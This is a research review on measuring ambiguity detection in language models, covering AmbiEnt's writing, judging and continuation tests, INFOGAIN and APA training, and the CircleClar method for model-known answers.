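For 89.7 percent of the pairs, most workers accepted every reading and confirmed its label. Liu and colleagues used this figure as the human reference when they tested six models, the newest being GPT-4. Their three tests used only ambiguous sentences.

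In the writing test, the model was told that a sentence was ambiguous and asked for two or three readings, each with its label. The prompt included four solved examples. Three crowd workers judged each of 50 answers without knowing that a model had written them. An answer counted as right if the majority accepted every reading and every label. GPT-4's answers were right 32 percent of the time. Comparing this with 89.7 percent is somewhat unfair, since that figure measures how often people approve of linguists' rewrites, not how well people write their own.

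The 32 percent figure may be too high. "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" can mean that she advises him to follow his dreams, or that he follows them by ignoring her. ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added that he therefore does, or does not, follow his dreams, without stating either reading. The workers could accept this because the addition forces the right reading, but it doesn't identify what is ambiguous.

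In the judging test, the model read a sentence and one of its readings, and had to say whether four statements were true.

| Statement about the reading | Right answer | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence may mean this | True | 91.6% |
| It does not necessarily mean this | True | 68.8% |
| It cannot mean this | False | 81.8% |
| It can only mean this | False | 9.9% |

GPT-4 averaged 63.0 percent, where guessing would score 50. It got all four statements right for only 2.5 percent of readings, while guessing would do so for 6.25 percent. For 76 percent of the pairs of readings, it accepted both readings as possible but also accepted each as the only possible one.

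Nobody gave these four statements to people. In the closest human comparison, workers accepted 96.7 percent of true readings, not far above GPT-4's 91.6 percent for "may mean". But the test contained no false readings, so a model could do well on "may mean" by agreeing with everything. LLaMA scored 96.1 percent on it while also agreeing 88 percent of the time that the sentence could not have the same meaning. GPT-4's failure on "can only mean" is more informative, since it apparently accepted the reading it was shown without considering others.

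The continuation test is the closest of the three to sampling readings. A model that keeps both meanings of "John and Anna are married" in play should expect the text that follows to fit either one. Liu and colleagues had each model write 100 one-sentence continuations of a rewrite d. They then compared how probable each continuation c was after the rewrite and after the ambiguous sentence a:

average of log₂ P(c | d) − log₂ P(c | a)

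This average estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Suppose the model treats the ambiguous sentence as a mixture of its readings and gives reading d a weight w. Then P(c | a) is at least w × P(c | d), so the divergence is at most log₂(1/w). This bound is 1 bit when w is one-half and 6.6 bits when w is 1 percent. A large divergence can therefore mean that the model almost ignores a reading.

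To decide when a divergence was too large, the researchers made a distractor by replacing a noun in the ambiguous sentence, for example "school" with "library". A model passed if every true reading had a lower divergence than the distractor. The table shows the results of all three tests in percent.

| Model | Readings written correctly | Statements judged correctly | Continuation test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
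| FLAN-T5 | 0 | 56.4 | 81.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | 10 | 55.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-3 | 2 | 57.8 | 75.7 |
| InstructGPT | 4 | 49.6 | 71.4 |
| ChatGPT | 18 | 57.7 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 32 | 63.0 | not tested |
| Guessing | – | 50 | 32.8 |
| Human reference | 89.7 | none | none |

FLAN-T5 was the worst at writing out the readings of ambiguous sentences but the best at the continuation test. This may be due more to the test's design than to the model's ability. Changing a noun to make the distractor often changes the topic, so a model that recognized only one meaning could still assign lower probability to the distractor's continuations. The rewrites also tend to be more formal than the originals, which affects the probabilities even when the meaning is the same. Because people supplied the readings, the test can show that a model misses one of them, but not whether it would find two readings in a clear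 sentence.

Stating the intended reading of an ambiguous sentence helped people much more than it helped some models. In their preprint, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-3 labeled 31.2 percent of AmbiEnt's readings correctly from the ambiguous sentences and 30.6 percent from rewrites that stated the intended reading. A Llama 2 chat model's accuracy fell from 28.0 to 26.6 percent with the rewrites, but reached 49.1 percent when the model received the same information as a clarifying question and answer. Zhang and Choi suggest that the rewrites sound unnatural because they change as few words as possible.

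### Ambiguous political claims

Liu and colleagues also tried small classifiers that could assign several labels to a pair. The best one predicted the exact set of labels for 43.6 percent of AmbiEnt's pairs, including unambiguous ones, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing. They then used a related classifier to look for misleading political claims.

A language model paraphrased each of 200 claims five times. The classifier took the claim as the premise and each paraphrase as the hypothesis, and flagged the claim if any paraphrase received more than one label. The method relies on an effect that Chen and colleagues describe as a weakness of paraphrasing. If a paraphrase keeps only one reading of the claim, it follows from the claim under that reading but not under another, so the claim must be ambiguous.

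The classifier flagged 88.8 percent of the claims in which PolitiFact's fact-checkers had noted an ambiguity. Its precision was only 12.4 percent, so it flagged about seven times as many claims as the fact-checkers had.

Some of the apparent false alarms were real ambiguities. One claim put Rhode Island "almost dead last" for the time that murderers must serve before they can get parole, which could mean the shortest time or the longest. Another could mean either that Donald Trump made a promise about guns in schools on his first day in office or that he promised to act on that day. Neither fact-check mentioned the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues found many such cases but don't report how many, so the true precision is unknown. A fact-check that doesn't mention ambiguity is also weak evidence that a human would label the claim "clear", because the fact-checker was assessing whether the claim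 was true.

### Results for newer models

In *Correct-Detect*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answer "Ambiguous" on 62 ambiguous AmbiEnt items. Neither model gave that answer when told to use it for questions it found ambiguous. When the models were told to stop and consider whether there was enough context to answer confidently, GPT-4o flagged 13 items and Llama flagged one.

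The format may understate how often the models detect ambiguity, because "neutral" means that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, and a model that detects two readings could reasonably choose it. The same researchers found the opposite tendency on AmbiCoref, the source of CLAMBER's pronoun sentences, which has no equivalent answer. With the first instruction, GPT-4o flagged 83 percent of the ambiguous sentences but named the right person in only 42 percent of the clear ones. People expressed at least some doubt about 78 percent of the ambiguous sentences and chose the right person in 77 percent of the clear ones.

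Sampling methods have also performed poorly on AmbiEnt, with one exception. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) tested several on 150 pairs, half of them ambiguous. The paper's own method, ShaQ, has a model mark the ambiguous phrases in a pair and write three possible meanings for each. The model then labels the pair five times under every combination of meanings. The table shows AUROC.

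| Method | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.508 | 0.455 | 0.429 |
| Answer disagreement, four measures | 0.567–0.593 | not reported | not reported |
| Hou and colleagues' score | 0.554 | 0.507 | 0.513 |
| ShaQ | 0.777 | 0.720 | 0.765 |

With 150 pairs, the margin of error near chance is about 0.09, so ShaQ is clearly better than guessing with all three models, but none of the existing methods is.

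The Shapley values in the title divide the ambiguity among the phrases. Suppose settling phrase A lowers the entropy of the labels by 0.6 bits, settling phrase B lowers it by 0.4, and settling both lowers it by 0.8. Phrase A accounts for 0.6 bits if it is settled first and 0.4 if it is settled second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Phrase B accounts for 0.4 or 0.2 bits, so its Shapley value is 0.3.

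The phrases' values always add up to the total, here 0.8 bits, which is the quantity Hou and colleagues proposed. The higher AUROC must therefore come from how ShaQ finds and states the possible meanings, not from dividing the total among phrases. ShaQ's prompts define ambiguity as a difference in meaning that can change the label, as AmbiEnt does, and include examples of clear and ambiguous pairs. The advantage doesn't carry over fully to AmbigQA, where GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.636 with ShaQ and 0.646 with Hou and colleagues' score.

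### Other reasons why annotators disagree

In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) distinguish label disagreements caused by ambiguous wording from those caused by unclear instructions or by differences between annotators, such as background knowledge or carelessness. They argue that a system should first detect whether a sentence is ambiguous, then identify the kind of ambiguity and write out the readings, and only then decide what follows from each reading.

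Jayaweera and Dorr separate ambiguity from other causes of annotator disagreement mainly because better instructions can remove some disagreement, and some of the rest is plain error, but an ambiguous sentence stays ambiguous whoever labels it. A detector trained on all disagreement would not learn to distinguish these causes. Agreement doesn't prove that a sentence is clear either, because two annotators can choose the same label while reading it differently. Jayaweera and Dorr acknowledge that no established method can yet separate the causes.

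What counts as ambiguity is also open to dispute. Their taxonomy attributes unclear references to poor instructions, while AmbiEnt treats them as ambiguity. AmbiEnt also counts a sentence as ambiguous if readers differ over how likely the hypothesis is. In one example, an organization "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people" when a building opens, and the hypothesis is that there is already a waiting list. Readers may agree on what the sentence means and differ only in what they are willing to infer from it.

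The crowd worker study suggests a way to test whether a sentence's wording causes disagreement, which is to rewrite the sentence so that it states one reading. If agreement rises, the wording was probably part of the cause. If people still disagree, the cause is more likely to be the instructions or the annotators.

### Texts that divide people and models

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared disagreement among people with disagreement among models. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three authors, all PhD students, gave every text a yes-or-no label, such as whether it was about gun control. Thirteen models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labeled the same texts using the same written instructions.

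To measure how a model did on difficult texts, the researchers set aside one person's label. They called the text clear if the other two people agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared the model's label with the one set aside. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models matched the set-aside label on about 89 percent of clear texts and 66 percent of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81 and 65 percent.

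With three people and two labels, when two people disagree, the person set aside must agree with one of them and so is always in the majority. The 66 percent is therefore how often models matched the majority label on split texts, where guessing would give 50 percent. A model could have scored 100 percent, so the test's design didn't make the drop inevitable.

The models also disagreed more with one another on these texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. In the studies with higher agreement, the impurity averaged 0.075 when all three people agreed and 0.250 when they didn't, which is about what an 11–2 split among the models would give. On samples from two of the studies, subject experts agreed 93 percent of the time where the models agreed most and 60 percent where the models agreed least.

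This is good evidence that people and models find the same texts hard to label. It doesn't show that those texts have two meanings, because the study calls a text ambiguous whenever two people label it differently, and nobody wrote out the meanings. A text with two meanings would count as clear if everyone happened to read it the same way.

The instructions can matter a lot. In one of the paper's own experiments, the researchers rewrote the instructions for a study of advice to leaders in international crises, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected score. Part of the rise may come from familiarity, since the same people wrote the new rules and had already labeled the texts once. Several recent models also came closer to the human labels,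 while two small older ones did worse.

Nakamura and colleagues also ran seven open models ten times on each text, which is close to the usual way of measuring answer disagreement. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41 percent of the texts that people disagreed on and 11 percent of the others. The figures were 31 and 13 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and 6 and 1 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two groups of texts, so repeated answers from one model were a less dependable sign of human disagreement than a comparison of different models.

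## Ambiguity defined by what the model knows

Most studies count a model as wrong if it doesn't flag a question that people labeled "ambiguous". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, argue that the model may lack the information it needs to detect a second reading. For example, an AmbigQA question asks about a "national championship". A model can interpret this as either tennis or golf only if it has information about national championships in both sports. They call the ambiguity that a particular model can detect "perceived ambiguity". Cole and colleagues had remarked that ambiguity depends on the interpreter, which in this definition is the model.

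A lack of knowledge doesn't explain every miss, though. When asked "When did the revolution begin?", Llama 2 7B answered 1917, Mistral 7B answered 1789 and Llama 2 13B answered 1775. Each date is correct for a different revolution. All three models almost certainly know of more than one, so they probably defaulted to different readings. Under Kim and colleagues' argument, a miss is excusable only if the model doesn't know the alternatives.

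### How INFOGAIN works

INFOGAIN, their measure of perceived ambiguity, compares a question with a more specific version of it. The prompt tells the model to add details such as a place or a period if the question is ambiguous, and to repeat the question if it is clear. The model writes one rewrite, choosing the most likely next token at each step. Kim and colleagues then calculate how uncertain the model is, on average, about each token of a text x:

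H(x) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ(v) is the probability that the model gives to v as the i-th token. For a question x and its rewrite x′,

INFOGAIN = H(x) − H(x′)

A positive value means that the rewrite's tokens are, on average, easier to predict than the question's. Kim and colleagues treat a question as ambiguous for the model if the value is above 0.1. They reason that adding a missing detail makes the model more certain if it has the relevant knowledge. The model's uncertainty should stay about the same if the question needs no added detail or the model lacks that knowledge.

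Suppose a question has four tokens with entropies of 4, 3, 3 and 2, for an average of 3. The model adds two tokens at the end with entropies of 1 and 2, which lowers the average to 15/6, or 2.5. INFOGAIN is 0.5, so the question counts as ambiguous. The measure uses one rewrite and no answers, so it doesn't capture disagreement between answers or between readings.

The example also reveals a weakness. These models predict text from left to right, so words added at the end can't change the entropies of the words before them. If a question has N tokens with an average entropy of H, and the model adds k tokens with an average entropy of h, then

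INFOGAIN = k(H − h)/(N + k)

The result is positive whenever the added words are easier to predict than the original ones, even if they don't settle which reading applies. (Words inserted in the middle can also change the entropies of later words, so this formula doesn't cover them.)

This may explain one of the errors Kim and colleagues report. Llama 2 7B expanded "How many pages in a brave new world?" by adding "1932 novel" and "by Aldous Huxley", and INFOGAIN classed the question as ambiguous, although its human label is "clear". Kim and colleagues suggest that the cause was other works with the same title or different editions of the book. But "Aldous Huxley" is very easy to predict after the title. If editions are the reason, the human label is arguably wrong, since page counts differ between editions.

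A long expansion doesn't by itself produce a high score. The model expanded "bigg boss season 5 kannada" into a long description of the Indian television series, but INFOGAIN correctly classed the question as clear.

In another case, INFOGAIN missed a question that humans had labeled ambiguous, about who sings "Don't Mess Around with Jim". The model added "in the 1960s", although the song came out in 1972. Kim and colleagues say such a question should count as unknown to the model.

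### Training a model on the ambiguity it perceives

Kim and colleagues use INFOGAIN to choose training examples. Their method, Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA), has four steps:

1. The model answers AmbigQA's training questions. It handles a clear question correctly if its answer is right, and an ambiguous one if it asks for clarification.
2. Among the questions that the model handled wrongly, INFOGAIN selects those that seem ambiguous to the model, whatever their human labels.
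3. The model writes a clarifying question for each of them. In another version of the method, it gets a stock reply saying that the question is ambiguous.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give these replies to the selected questions. The training data also includes an equal number of questions that the model had answered correctly.

With model-written clarifying questions, APA had a higher F1 for ambiguous questions than training on all 10,036 human-labeled examples, by 0.8 to 7.0 points for all three models on all five new test sets. For Llama 2 7B, APA used only 3,088 questions. But the full training set also includes clear questions that the model can't answer, so the two training sets differ in more than the choice of ambiguous examples.

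A second experiment with Llama 2 7B kept the correctly answered questions fixed and varied only the examples the model learned to treat as ambiguous. The table shows F1 for ambiguous questions on SituatedQA-Geo, where questions are ambiguous because they don't specify a place.

| Examples treated as ambiguous in training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Highest INFOGAIN, whatever the human label | 43.1 |
| Random choice among those people labeled ambiguous | 39.3 |
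| Lowest INFOGAIN among those people labeled ambiguous | 35.0 |
| No training, flag every question | 33.8 |

The last row is calculated from the test set's 129 ambiguous and 506 clear questions. Training on the human-labeled examples with the lowest INFOGAIN was hardly better than flagging every question, so the choice of examples matters.

It is less clear whether ignoring the human labels helped. An earlier version of the experiment includes a useful extra condition that selects the examples with the highest INFOGAIN from those people had labeled ambiguous.

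| Examples treated as ambiguous in training | AmbigQA | SituatedQA, places | SituatedQA, times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, human-labeled | 64.7 | 36.2 | 38.8 |
| Highest INFOGAIN, human-labeled | 62.2 | 41.2 | 40.1 |
| Highest INFOGAIN, any label | 63.7 | 42.1 | 40.8 |
| No training, flag every question | 73.9 | 33.8 | 38.5 |

On the questions about places, ranking the human-labeled examples by INFOGAIN raised F1 by 5.0 points, and ignoring the human labels added only 0.9 more. On trivia questions that GPT-4o had made vague, the two gains were 8.5 and 2.2 points. So most of the improvement came from choosing well among questions that people also consider ambiguous. On AmbigQA, random human-labeled examples did best, but still worse than flagging every question.

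The rewriting prompt may also have favored SituatedQA. The prompt lists locations and time periods as details to add, and SituatedQA tests whether a model notices that one of these is missing. High-INFOGAIN examples may therefore resemble the test questions more closely than random examples do.

### What the training experiment can't settle

Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the selected questions humans had labeled ambiguous, but the size of the training set is a starting point for a rough estimate. Of its 3,088 questions, half (1,544) were clear ones that Llama 2 had answered correctly. That number stayed the same when the team raised the INFOGAIN threshold from 0.1 to 0.3, which implies that Llama 2 answered only 1,544 of the 5,287 clear training questions correctly.

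The candidates were therefore the other 3,743 clear questions and nearly all of the 4,749 ambiguous ones, since Llama 2 almost never asked for clarification before training. People had labeled about 56 percent of these candidates ambiguous. A random choice would have matched the human labels that often, so even a high overlap would be weak evidence that INFOGAIN tracks those labels.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues independently tested INFOGAIN and found that it was only slightly better than guessing at telling ambiguous AmbigQA questions from their rewrites.

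Because the candidates include clear questions that the model got wrong, APA may partly teach the model to ask for clarification when it doesn't know the answer. The scoring can't detect this because it looks for phrases such as "ambiguous", "not sure", "uncertain" and "doubt", so an admission of ignorance can count as recognizing ambiguity.

The scoring also doesn't depend on whether a clarifying question makes sense. For "Where was the old man and the sea published?", the model correctly added "in the usa" but then asked which book the title refers to. For a question about the last Triple Crown of horse racing, it added the year 2015 but asked only for "some more information".

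The tests also use the benchmarks' own labels, so a model lost points for not asking for clarification even if it had good reason to treat a question as unambiguous. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that perceived ambiguity is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't show that the model's judgments were correct where they differed from the human labels.

### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

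Tang and colleagues separate the two ideas with explicit definitions. For a question x, the world answer support W(x) is the set of all correct answers under any reading:

W(x) = {y : p*(y | x) > 0}

Here, p* is the true distribution of answers. The model-realizable support M(x) is the part of that set that the model can also produce:

M(x) = {y in W(x) : p(y | x) > 0}

In practice, they ignore answers with negligible probability. World ambiguity is the number of answers in W, and model ambiguity is the number in M. For the snake question, W contains Holloway and Johansson. If a model knows only the 2016 film, M contains only Johansson, so the question is ambiguous in the world but not for the model.

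M is part of W, so it can never be larger. A model's missing knowledge can therefore justify a missed ambiguity but not a false alarm. Unless the human labels are wrong, the many false alarms that Su and Cardie found are errors under both definitions. INFOGAIN, however, can class a question as ambiguous for a model even if the question has only one correct answer.

Both sets contain answers rather than readings, so a question with several readings that all lead to the same answer has a world ambiguity of 1 and counts as clear.

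Tang and colleagues also define a valid rewrite as one with exactly one correct answer, which must also be correct for the original question. They treat two rewrites as equivalent if they have the same answer. If every correct answer has at least one valid rewrite, then each answer corresponds to exactly one group of equivalent rewrites. This follows because the rewrites in a group all share one answer, two groups with the same answer would be the same group, and every answer has a group.

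Taken literally, these conditions allow a rewrite whose meaning is unrelated to the original question. Sterling Holloway was also Disney's first Winnie the Pooh, so "Who was Disney's first voice of Winnie the Pooh?" would be a valid rewrite of the snake question. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but say it doesn't happen in practice because they generate each rewrite from the original question.

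### Finding the answers that a model knows

The CircleClar method uses this link between answers and rewrites to estimate M. It asks the model six times to list every plausible answer to a question, then merges answers with the same meaning. For each remaining answer, the model rewrites the question so that it should have only that answer, then answers the rewritten question ten times. CircleClar keeps the original answer if it appears at least six times.

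Suppose a model lists Holloway, Johansson and Bill Murray for the snake question. It answers "Holloway" nine times when asked about the 1967 film and "Johansson" ten times when asked about the 2016 film. The rewrite for Murray also asks about the snake in the 2016 film, and the model again answers "Johansson", so CircleClar drops Murray. The two remaining answers give the question a score of 2, and CircleClar flags it.

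To check the estimates, Tang and colleagues tested which answers each model knew. They gave the model the benchmark's own rewrites and counted an answer as known if the model produced it at least nine times out of ten.

This check differs slightly from the formula for M. If a model always answers the original question with "Johansson" but says "Holloway" when asked about the 1967 film, the formula counts one answer and the check counts two. The check is more useful for judging a miss because it can distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that defaults to one reading.

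Larger and more capable models knew more of the valid answers, and the number they knew tracked the number of valid answers more closely from question to question. Even the strongest model knew far fewer answers per question, on average, than there were valid answers. Some of this gap may come from errors in AmbigQA's answer lists, since a model that knows the right date won't reproduce a wrong one. Still, the trend suggests that as models improve, missing knowledge explains fewer of their failures to flag ambiguous questions.

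The table shows how well four methods recovered the answers that each GPT model knew, measured by F1. HQ is AmbigQA-HQ, Tang and colleagues' hand-checked set.

| Method | GPT-5.4 mini, HQ | GPT-5.5, HQ | GPT-5.4 mini, AmbigQA | GPT-5.5, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' method, adapted | 63.9 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 69.0 |
| Fifty sampled answers | 55.5 | 61.8 | 39.6 | 44.8 |
| One request to list all answers | 59.4 | 68.5 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
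| CircleClar | 74.1 | 68.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |

CircleClar was best in seven of the twelve tests across all four models and three datasets, including the database requests in AMBROSIA. It did not come first with GPT-5.5 on either set of questions. Its advantage was clearer with small models, which list more wrong answers for it to filter out. With Qwen3-4B on AmbigQA-HQ, 63.5 percent of the answers it kept were right, compared with 39.8 percent for Hou and colleagues' method.

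Neither method had an entirely neutral test. For each model and dataset, Tang and colleagues gave Hou and colleagues' method the threshold that maximized its F1. CircleClar used one fixed threshold, but its final check is almost the same as the procedure that determined which answers counted as known.

CircleClar scored much lower on the original AmbigQA than on the hand-checked questions, a gap Tang and colleagues attribute to annotation errors. The dispute over AmbigQA's labels therefore extends to model-specific labels, which start from the same list of answers and carry over its mistakes.

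Tang and colleagues also tested CircleClar on 100 AmbigQA questions that people had labeled clear. It recovered exactly the right set of answers, which could be empty, for 84 percent of them with GPT-5.5 and for 67 to 80 percent with the other models. With GPT-5.5, it therefore wrongly flagged at most 16 percent of the clear questions as ambiguous. The true rate is probably lower, because returning a single wrong answer also counts as a failure.

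### From a list of answers to a response

The number of answers in M determines how the model should respond. It should abstain if it knows no valid answer, answer if it knows one, and ask for clarification if it knows two or more. CircleClar followed this rule best in most of the tests. Describing the rule in a prompt and asking the model to apply it worked little better than a general instruction to answer, ask or abstain.

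CircleClar was also the best overall at detecting which questions were ambiguous for a particular model, while most of the other methods were close to chance. But the main AmbigQA test set contained only questions that people had labeled ambiguous. If the detection test used the same set, the task was to find the questions for which the model knew at least two answers. A detector that correctly recognized several readings in every question would then score 0.5, the same as guessing.

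The rule also has a drawback for users. Suppose a model has heard of both *Jungle Book* films but knows only the 2016 cast, and 100 users ask who voiced the snake. Half of them mean the 2016 film and half mean the other one.

| Response | Right answers | Wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately, as the rule requires | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Ask which film, then answer if possible | 50 | 0 | 50 |

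Asking prevents 50 wrong answers, though it doesn't produce more right ones. The model could also avoid misleading users by answering "Scarlett Johansson, in the 2016 film". Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M leaves out readings that a model recognizes but can't answer. Their rule makes more sense for a model that doesn't know of the 1967 film and so can't ask about it.

### Should a flag change when the model changes?

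Lee and colleagues object that if ambiguity depends on a model's knowledge, flags will change whenever developers switch or update models. Their own definition, based on conflict between valid answers, avoids this.

They direct the objection at both CLAMBER and Kim and colleagues. CLAMBER counts a query with an invented name as ambiguous because the model can't know the name, whereas for Kim and colleagues, missing knowledge makes a question seem clear. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, the model should abstain. So even if ambiguity depends on the model, it remains unclear whether an unknown name should lead it to flag a question as ambiguous.

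Lee and colleagues also tested APA with two models on the factual questions in QuireQA. Judging by its F1 scores, it flagged roughly nine in ten questions with Llama-2-7B but about half with Qwen2.5-14B. Differences in knowledge probably don't explain this gap, since Llama-2-7B, the less capable model, should find fewer readings and therefore flag fewer questions. But Lee and colleagues describe their version of APA as using variation in the model's answers, so the result may not apply to INFOGAIN.

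Their own detector, ARCHIVE, can also flag different questions when the model changes. On the same questions, its F1 for ambiguous questions was slightly lower with Llama-2-7B (59.0) than with Qwen2.5-14B. But the labels stay the same, so developers can tell whether an update made the detector better or worse.

Tang and colleagues reply that the right response depends on the model giving it. A model that knows both casts can use the user's clarification, while a model that knows neither can't answer whichever film the user names. This is a good argument for considering the model's knowledge when choosing a response, but it doesn't require a new definition of an ambiguous question. Tang and colleagues themselves keep world ambiguity as a separate quantity.

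### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Comparing models requires labels that don't depend on the model. Otherwise, a model that has learned at most one valid answer to each question could get a perfect score by never flagging anything. Flags that replace human annotation also need a fixed definition, because other systems may later train on them.

A chat system that answers from memory has to account for both what the question could mean and which answers the model can give. The model's memory matters less if the system can search the web, because the system can look up the 1967 cast once the user chooses that film. World ambiguity is then the better guide to whether the system should ask for clarification.

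Perceived ambiguity is most useful for working on a single model. Kim and colleagues' results support using it to choose training examples, preferably from questions that people have also labeled ambiguous. Developers can also use Tang and colleagues' check to find out why a model missed an ambiguity, by giving it a version of the question rewritten for each reading. If the model answers only one version correctly, it may lack the knowledge to recognize the other reading. If it answers both correctly, it had the knowledge to notice the ambiguity, and the miss is an error under either definition.
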